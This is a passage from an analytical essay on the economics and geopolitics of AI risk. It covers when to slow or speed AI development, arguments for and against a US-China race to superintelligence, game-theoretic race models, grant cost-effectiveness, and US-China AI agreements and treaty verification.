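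At 0.8% a century, delaying AI by ten years would expose the world to only about 0.08 percentage points of existing risk. If AI carries a 10% existential risk, as Ord estimates, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk to 9.9%. At the simulation's higher hazard of 0.1% a year, the exposure would be about one percentage point, and the risk from AI would have to fall to 9%. An AI safety researcher might find it plausible that ten well-used years could remove a tenth of the danger, but a badly designed pause might remove none of it, and would also delay any help that AI could give against other threats.

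### Speeding up protection first

A donor could bring protective technologies forward while leaving dangerous ones on their original schedule, rather than speeding up or slowing down everything. This is called differential technological development.

Suppose AI systems that can help people design new viruses arrive in 2030, good defences arrive in 2035, and the risk in between is 0.5% a year, or 2.5 percentage points in total. Bringing all technology forward by two years leaves the gap and the total risk unchanged, but bringing forward only the defences cuts the gap to three years and the total to 1.5 points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may well do more good than changing the speed of research in general.

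*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes an argument that, if transformative AI is near, even a few years of putting some effort into goals other than faster science could be quite valuable. This would not require slowing science down. The paper also notes that in standard economic models, and apparently in the data, societies care more about safety as they get richer. If that is right, people in rich countries should already be moving money from growth to safety, and the best economic argument for growth is also a reason to spend some of its proceeds on protection now.

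It isn't always obvious which technologies protect us. Research on how viruses spread helps both vaccine makers and attackers, and an AI that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. The approach works best where the protective use is clear, as with better masks or cleaner indoor air.

### How much risk faster progress is worth

Where speed does add to the danger, people might still want some of it, because they value being rich and healthy as well as surviving. Charles Jones's model of AI gives a simple rule for when to stop. It is worth continuing to use AI that raises consumption but could cause extinction as long as

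value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk.

The left side is about 6 in the United States today. With the 10% growth and 1% yearly risk of Jones's earlier example, the right side is 10, so people should use the AI. With a 2% risk, the right side is 5, so they should not start using it. Under the rule, the highest yearly risk people should accept for 10% growth is about 1.7% at today's income.

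The ceiling falls as people get richer, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. In Jones's example, how soon they should stop depends on γ.

| γ | When to stop | Income by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | after 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | after 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

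A small disagreement about the value of money thus changes the acceptable risk by a factor of eight or more. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is today, so nobody should accept more than a 14% chance of extinction to get it. With γ = 1 there is no such limit, and enough wealth would justify almost any risk. Most people would probably find that absurd, which is some evidence for a higher γ.

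Longer lives are an important exception, as *AI acceleration*, an essay in favour of faster AI, notes in its summary of Jones's results. People who are already rich gain little from more money, but they value an extra year of life as much as a year they stand to lose. Suppose people face a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. If AI halved their chance of dying, they would accept a 25% risk of extinction even if their incomes didn't rise. If they valued all future years equally, they would accept a 50% risk.

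In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today and is much more willing to accept risk than in *Astronomical Waste*. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die every year, or roughly 0.75%. If superintelligence could end ageing and most disease, those who died during a delay would lose the very long lives they might have had. Suppose launching it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. For people alive today, waiting another year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, because the 0.75% who die that year would each lose an 80% chance of a very long life (0.75% × 80% = 0.6%).

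On this view, it makes sense to wait while safety research is progressing rapidly and to go ahead once it slows. The most useful time to wait is probably when a system is nearly finished, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like.

The calculation gives no weight to people who are not yet born, which is a much stronger assumption than giving them less weight than the living. Plenty of people who care mostly about their own families would still think it terrible if humanity ended with them, even if their own last years were pleasant. If the loss of all future generations were nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the improvement needed to justify waiting another year would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 percentage points. If the future could last a billion years and counted in full, as in *Astronomical Waste*, almost any improvement would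 be enough.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

All these calculations assume that we know the risk, but in practice people learn about it as they go. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies two ways of learning. Companies can learn about a technology by using it more widely, but if it turns out to be dangerous, they may be unable to undo the damage. They can also learn by waiting, since some side effects appear only over time, but everyone goes without the benefits in the meantime.

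Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 10 to society, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing harm worth 100. Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the benefit by 5%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6. But a company that would receive the full benefit and suffer only 1 of the 100 in harm would rather go ahead immediately, because it expects 7.8 from doing so and at most 7.6 from waiting.

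Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far a company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator raises or keeps in place as evidence arrives. They prove that in their model, when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants, no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator only has to worry about the company going too fast, because the company in the model always cares less about harm than society does. If even this company chooses to stay below the cap, perhaps to keep its options open in case bad news arrives later, society can expect to do at least as well as if the company had gone up to the cap.

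Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. By contrast, a future government might break a promise to pause for ten years as soon as the technology looked profitable. The same approach works if the purpose of waiting is to develop protections, provided that harms are easier to fix while the technology is still used on a small scale.

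Such a cap could allow fast progress in fields where early results are reassuring and slow it where they are not, so nobody has to decide in advance whether growth is dangerous. But it needs a regulator who can measure how far a technology has spread and recognise a warning sign. The model also includes only one company. If a company in another country ignored the cap, waiting would give the first country more time to learn, but the other company might still build the dangerous system.

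## Whether racing or restraint makes the AI transition safer

The American government can limit how fast American companies build dangerous AI, but it can't limit Chinese companies in the same way. Many officials and AI executives conclude that the United States should build it first and use its lead to make the technology safe. Their critics think racing would create most of the danger, even for the country that won.

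Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country is racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to build AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that slows its own companies and tries to slow its rivals.

### The case for building first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who with Trammell argued that faster growth is usually safer, makes the best-known case for building superintelligence before rivals do. He expects it to fit decades of military research into a few years, and he uses the Gulf War to show how much that could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner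 thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner wants free countries to hold that lead partly because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a revolt, but robots programmed to obey one person could not. He trusts free societies because they can find and correct their mistakes, and says he isn't assuming that Americans have better values.

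He also thinks a lead makes AI safer to build. Developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they can control a system. A country with a two-year lead could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking a treaty. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

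Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, start from the economics of war. Germany and Japan had the better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies' larger economies eventually overwhelmed them. American car makers, for instance, helped to produce tanks and aircraft. If transformative AI made China's economy much larger than America's, China might also gain the military advantage. Prasad and Welch also compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no natural end because either side could always build another battleship. In such a race the United States has to stay ahead constantly. Even a brief Chinese lead might persuade Xi Jinping that he had only a short time in which to take Taiwan.

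The last point also counts against racing, because as the United States pulled ahead, China could feel the same pressure to act. If a country that falls behind can catch up later, it has less reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to be first. Prasad and Welch themselves make an exception if worries about existential safety become overwhelming.

The Trump administration favors racing and opposes slowing down. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In a speech quoted in *Please don't win the AI race*, Trump says of the race that "America is going to win it".

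### How one country could outgrow the rest

Fearon argued that even a much richer country could not conquer a nuclear power, but it may not need to conquer its rivals to dominate them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, just by growing faster than they do.

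The first argument relies on growth that keeps accelerating. When two economies both grow at 3% a year, their relative size never changes. But if AI makes growth feed on itself, as in Roodman's model, a larger economy may also grow faster. Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the pace. In the table, two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output and k is 0.005, so they begin by growing at rates of 30% and 20% a year.

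| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Real economies would hit physical limits before growing this fast, but the gap could become enormous first.

This works only if a country starts with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought thinks the United States' lead in AI could take it past half on its own, and estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. Ordinary growth work would hardly change the American share, since a reform that made the economy 5% larger would raise it from 25% to about 26%.

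The main objection to racing is that copying is easier than inventing, which is why catch-up growth can be so fast. The Chinese company behind the AI model DeepSeek-R1, for example, built on American training methods. To stop such copying, the American government would have to prevent its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Preventing these sales would also be hard because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would make a lot of money by showing a German factory how to build better robots, but Germany would then have those robots.

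Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A group of allies might withhold it from authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips, and a small group that had seized power in one country might withhold it from everyone else.

Forethought's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could dwarf every economy on the planet. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. But even a 60% share could make its lead permanent. Without new resources, other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent.

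A country can fall behind in this way without becoming poor. The smaller economy in the table almost triples in size while its share of world output falls from 40% to 2%. How bad it is to lose depends on what the winner does with its power, and this strongly affects whether countries race at all.

### Why winning might not be worth it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence but argues that they are reasons not to race. For superintelligence to give one country a decisive military advantage, AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear weapons. But people are most likely to lose control of AI during a sudden jump, and a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. If AI improves gradually, both dangers are smaller, but so is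 the military advantage from winning the race.

They add that a government able to defeat every foreign army could also ignore its own courts and voters. A democracy that wants to win the race therefore has to avoid a war, keep control of the AI and remain a democracy afterwards. If it had an 80% chance of managing each of these, given that it had managed the ones before, its chance of managing all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

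According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't see what it is doing, or think they might win. The first condition contradicts the racers' own assumptions, and a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. That leaves rivals who think they might win, which means a close race. Aschenbrenner thinks this is the most dangerous kind because neither side can pause for safety without risking falling behind. A long lead gives more time for safety but also gives the rival more reason to attack, and I can't find a convincing answer to this problem in his essay. He hopes that offering to share the benefits once the United States is clearly winning would prevent an attack, but he also expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially.

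Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racers also put too much faith in technical safety research. Researchers might learn to make AI do what its owners want, but the owners could still misuse it, or a rival could start a war to stop them. Society might also break down under a series of rapid changes, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer had any real say. If these four dangers and AI takeover each had an independent 5% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%, and removing the risk of AI takeover would lower it only to about 19%. Reducing the other four risks takes new laws and institutions, which can't be hurried.

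Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could eventually do much of the research themselves. Both points have some merit, but a country that doubles the pace of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. And discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

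Winning the race may also bring a smaller military advantage than racers expect. An army with superintelligence might easily defeat one that uses today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly worse than its own. And a large lead is hard to keep while rivals can steal the technology. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means keeping out the most capable governments. Aschenbrenner is just as worried about theft, so people who disagree about racing can still agree that the companies need much better security.

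Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this case is unrealistic, because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. As an alternative to racing, they consider a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that governments deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They think this might delay superintelligence, but probably not for long. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres that a rival could attack. A mistaken attack could also start a nuclear war.

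### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks the more practical question of what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China and showed it to the world. China would then know that AGI is possible and would have every reason to catch up.

If the United States led in AI, it could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, share the technology, or simply enjoy 10% growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that governments would choose anything drastic, and compares the problem to the one the United States faced after building the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow while the United States still could, which might have preserved its monopoly but was never going to happen. The Soviet Union built its own bomb. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would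 Undermine America’s National Security*, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal. But China would have to believe both that it had lost and that a country powerful enough to break its promises would keep them. Outgrowing China would take longer than a year, unless growth had already become extremely fast. In the table above, the larger economy's share rises only from 60% to 63% in the first year.

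The United States could also spend the year making its own AI safe, which would be worthwhile if the first system is the most dangerous. But this would not stop China from building an unsafe one a year later, so a racing country that cares about safety also needs a plan for the second and third countries that build superintelligence.

### A game with two countries

A simple game illustrates the disagreement. Two equally capable countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely to win if both race or both hold back.

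If both countries race, each can expect 0.80 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 48. A country that races alone can expect 0.85 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20), or about 78.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 57 each | A 24, B 78 |
| **A races** | A 78, B 24 | 48 each |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 48 each, although both would prefer 57. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty would not last.

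Now suppose that losing is worth 80 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits and leaves the loser alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 85.5 each | A 69.7, B 83.3 |
| **A races** | A 83.3, B 69.7 | 72 each |

A now does better by holding back if B does, but still does slightly better by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 51% likely to do the same. It would lose only about 2 if its rival raced instead, while mutual restraint would gain each country 13.5 compared with mutual racing.

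Mutual restraint becomes stable once losing the race is worth about 74. If losing is worth more than about 86, a country should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

The second threshold also applies to a donor who cares about everyone equally. If China is certain to race, and the donor assigns a value of 100 to a future in which the United States wins, the donor should want the United States to race only if a future in which China wins is worth less than about 86. A donor who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship will probably value that future far lower. But if the donor thinks both governments would behave about equally well, they should want the United States to hold back, since this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%.

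Restraint can also become stable if catastrophe is much worse than losing. In the first version, where losing is worth 20, mutual restraint is stable if each country values catastrophe at −212 or less. If each values it below −484, neither should race, whatever the other does.

Aschenbrenner would probably object to the 15% risk when only one country races. If the leader could use its lead to cut the risk to 5%, the world would be as safe as under mutual restraint. But this only works if the rival stays far behind, and given these numbers, the rival has a strong reason to catch up.

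### What the formal models add

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race in which competitors can move faster by neglecting safety. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the temptation to neglect safety in that model is strongest when competitors are nearly level, and having more competitors or knowing too much about a rival's progress makes things worse. Inspections that show whether a rival is keeping a promise could therefore help, but information about how far ahead it is could do harm.

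Roussel and colleagues think this model makes catastrophe too mild by treating it as never worse than complete defeat. In their own model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, the harm from catastrophe can be any multiple of the benefit from a safe victory. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable countries.

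| Assumptions | Mutual restraint becomes stable if catastrophe is at least | Racing stops being stable at |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything; little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence | 1.6 times as bad | 8.9 times |
| The same, with twice as much doubt | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Little doubt, but the loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, in which case both countries should stop. But a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, or that its effects would be temporary, might put that ratio much lower.

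When one country has a lead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing, which should worry Aschenbrenner. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both raced, the stakes are winner-takes-all, and little doubt remains about how to build superintelligence. The leader will pause, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The rival will keep racing until that figure reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two figures "Subversion".

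They also argue that governments are coming to see catastrophe as worse. They cite polls in which most Americans wanted to wait until superintelligence was safe, and the international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. This is weak evidence about the US government, which matters most, because its plan to win the race came a year after that agreement.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that, in his model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether countries race. The game above helps show why. When A joins B's race, the chance of catastrophe rises from 15% to 20%, so A has some reason to stay out. If the chance were 20% either way, A would gain 25.6 by joining, however terrible the catastrophe.

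Tan calls the range in which countries race despite expecting to end up worse off the "suicide region". Let π be the chance that AI is safe, V its value to the winner, I the cost of deploying it and D the harm from a catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, a country will deploy first when V is above I/π, but doing so is worthwhile in itself only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 100, countries race as soon as AI is worth 10, although they should wait until it is worth 35. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, rises to 1,000, they still race at 10 but should wait until 260. A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. This reason grows with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe may race hardest.

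Tan considers making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the harm, though no one would be left to collect after an extinction. Tan also considers having the winner share AI's value with the loser. When D is 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives at least about 42% of that value, for much the same reason that restraint became stable in the game when losing was worth 80.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back does not make the rival more careful. He contrasts it with a model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, which covers the period before a race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of being first. Both models can be right, and together they suggest that an agreement is easier to reach before either side is close to deploying AGI.

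*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, having more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm spends more of its budget on speed. When there are few firms, each can expect to benefit from building AGI. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

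In the model, giving every firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. A few firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk, but the risk can rise if there are many firms. Economic growth that gives AI companies bigger budgets could therefore raise or lower the risk, and Yudkowsky's worry about growth applies most clearly when many firms are racing. In the model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly can also get its competitors to slow down, a possibility Tan leaves out.

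### Whether the two countries are racing

All these models start with competitors who want to be first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) warns against confusing how people behave with what is good for them. Chess champions who compete hard are making a mistake if all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI companies to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Seeing another city pull in a horse is not a good reason to want one if it might be full of soldiers.

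The United States looks like it is racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. Its AI companies have tripled their research effort every year, and its government wants to win and restricts China's access to advanced chips. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But in December of that year, Katzke and Futerman thought most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

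The evidence about China is weaker. A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public statements nor investment showed China to be racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite the study, argued in mid-2025 that no real race had begun anywhere, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free for anyone to download. As evidence of a race, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced in late 2025 plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese government would do to be first.

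This evidence could soon be out of date. Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing in earnest once AI began to automate software engineering, and AI has since taken over much of that work. Large secret state projects, limits on researchers' travel, or a decision by Chinese companies to stop releasing their models would be signs that he was right. Higher spending alone would be weaker evidence, because AI is also worth building for commercial reasons.

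On the public evidence, American companies are racing each other with their government's encouragement, and the Chinese government may not be racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, the United States could slow down and lose less than supporters of racing fear, and competition between American companies would be a more urgent problem than competition with China. But a US government that slowed down would need to notice quickly if China started racing, because a two-month lead could disappear before anyone agreed on how to respond.

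## What more money, work or policy could change

A government that slowed its own AI companies would need to notice quickly if a rival did not. A donor could help to pay for ways of doing that, or could put the same money into growth. Knowing which problem is larger isn't enough to choose between them, because a donor buys only a small change in either:

value of a grant = cost of the problem × share of the problem that the grant removes.

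A $1 million grant that would remove a billionth of a problem costing the world $100 trillion would produce $100,000 of benefit, a tenth of what the grant cost. If the same money would remove a ten-thousandth of a problem costing $100 billion, it would produce $10 million of benefit, so spending it on the smaller problem would do 100 times as much good.

### What growth funders expect for their money

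Economists usually find that research is worth many times what it costs. Berger and Reid cite an estimate by Benjamin Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns $14.40 to society. A foundation also has to compare that return with what else it could do with the dollar.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind the Abundance and Growth Fund, compares projects on a scale where giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year scores 1. Giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year scores about 100. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, its researcher Matt Clancy (2023) estimated what average spending on science scores, after allowing for the danger that science will make new weapons possible. His estimates range from 50 to 330, depending on the model and the size of the danger, and his preferred figure is about 70.

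An average dollar of research funding does a little less good than a dollar given to a very poor person. In 2025 a grant had to score about 2,100 to meet the foundation's bar, 30 times what average science funding achieves, which is why the foundation mostly backs policy changes instead of paying for more research. A $1 million campaign would just reach the bar if it made $1 billion of public research funding 3% more productive, which is equivalent to adding $30 million of research.

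The foundation treats housing the same way. It valued an extra home in an American city with a severe shortage at just over $400,000, so a grant meets its bar if it produces one home for about every $200 spent. New York's City of Yes reform may add 80,000 homes. A campaign solely responsible for the reform would have been worth funding at up to $16 million, and one that raised its chance of passing by ten percentage points at up to $1.6 million. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because the foundation had not published its full housing calculation when it gave them.

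The fund committed to spend at least $120 million over three years from March 2025. Berger and Reid chose three years because political support can fade quickly, and they thought that was long enough to see early signs of progress. Half of the first $120 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation's main backer, which raised its spending in these fields only from about $15 million to $20 million a year. Most of the extra money came from other donors, who might not have given it to AI safety instead.

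The foundation's separate Global Growth Fund is for poorer countries. On the same scale, an extra dollar of income is worth about 20 times as much to someone on $2,500 a year as to someone on $50,000. A reform in the poorer country would therefore reach a bar of 2,100 if each dollar of grant money raised incomes there by $105 in total, compared with $2,100 in the richer one. But as Hillebrandt and Halstead admitted, it is hard to show that a grant caused a country to grow.

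### When the benefits of science outweigh its dangers

The danger in Clancy's model is that advances in biology will let terrorists design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He leaves AI out because companies drive its progress, while most basic research in biology still happens in universities. His figure of 70 therefore can't justify paying for faster AI.

He first considers dangers that kill people without ending civilisation. The benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year, or about 12 million people today. He compares this limit with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks, half of them specialists and half superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions). Both groups expected far fewer deaths than the limit, although they disagreed about how likely a disaster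 was.

| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters matters much more once extinction is included. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the specialists' figures, faster science does more good than harm only if the long-run future is worth less than about 100 years of present wellbeing. If that limit is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years using the superforecasters' figures.

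Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Even so, 14,000 years is much shorter than the million-year future that Ord considers. Someone who takes such a future seriously should be wary of speeding up all of science, unless they think faster science would also get the world through the dangerous period sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. For a donor who cares mainly about the next few generations, the case for better science policy looks strong.

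### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the White House referred to "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council referred to AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

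Much of the detail was still missing two months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

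Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the exchange on AI was a separate meeting. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (quoted in full in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

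This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from Shenzhen includes the new promise, as VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the promise would work. It would also be hard to check, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or simply approved it.

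The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is more practical, but it needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents call for a warning, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake.

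Others doubt that much more is possible for now. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in the same article, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Trump also said at the summit that he opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" AI.

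A private donor can't negotiate for a government but can pay for unofficial talks. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, who have signed joint statements on dangers that AI developers should never create. Such meetings can give officials ideas and contacts they can use later. The meetings are fairly cheap, but it is hard to know whether officials would have reached the same agreements without them.

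Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis begins. That seems sensible, since officials who have never used a channel may not trust a warning that arrives through it. A donor could pay for exercises in which former officials from both countries practise sending and answering alerts. These would show whether the participants understood the messages, but not whether a president would act on them.

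### What Cold War treaties can teach

Rival states have accepted checks much more intrusive than a telephone line. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over 50 years of international nuclear monitoring, required by more than a dozen agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that perhaps the closest comparison for a treaty on AI is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their ability to launch nuclear weapons.

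This record shows that hostile governments can make such agreements and check them, but not how much safer the agreements made the world. The number of warheads had peaked in 1986, and the two countries signed START in 1991 as the Cold War was ending, so better relations may have produced both the treaty and the lower risk of war. There is also much less evidence outside nuclear weapons. Only two other major post-war treaties required verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe, and the second has since been abandoned. The ban on biological weapons had no checks, and the Soviet Union broke it for decades.

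AI is harder to inspect than a missile because anyone can copy software. Most proposals therefore track the specialised chips that train the largest models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how a treaty could require inspections of every group of chips whose computing power exceeds a set limit. It assesses whether these inspections are technically possible, not whether governments and companies would accept them. It also covers only specialised AI chips, so a country might try to evade the limit by using large numbers of ordinary ones.

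*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and billions more on hiding them from inspectors. A donor's $100 million is small by comparison, but it would pay for research and trials, while governments would pay for the inspections.

### How long a verified pause could last

Even good inspections may eventually stop being enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a country that leads in AI and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but continue safety research, while the number of chips in each country keeps growing. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart its work before the follower catches up.

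A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, not six. About 81% of its early progress comes from learning from the leader, and this helps less as the gap closes. But the follower's computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause would catch up faster.

Gan then asks whether each country would keep to the agreement. In the worked example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A country that is caught in time ends up back in the race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught is at least q, where

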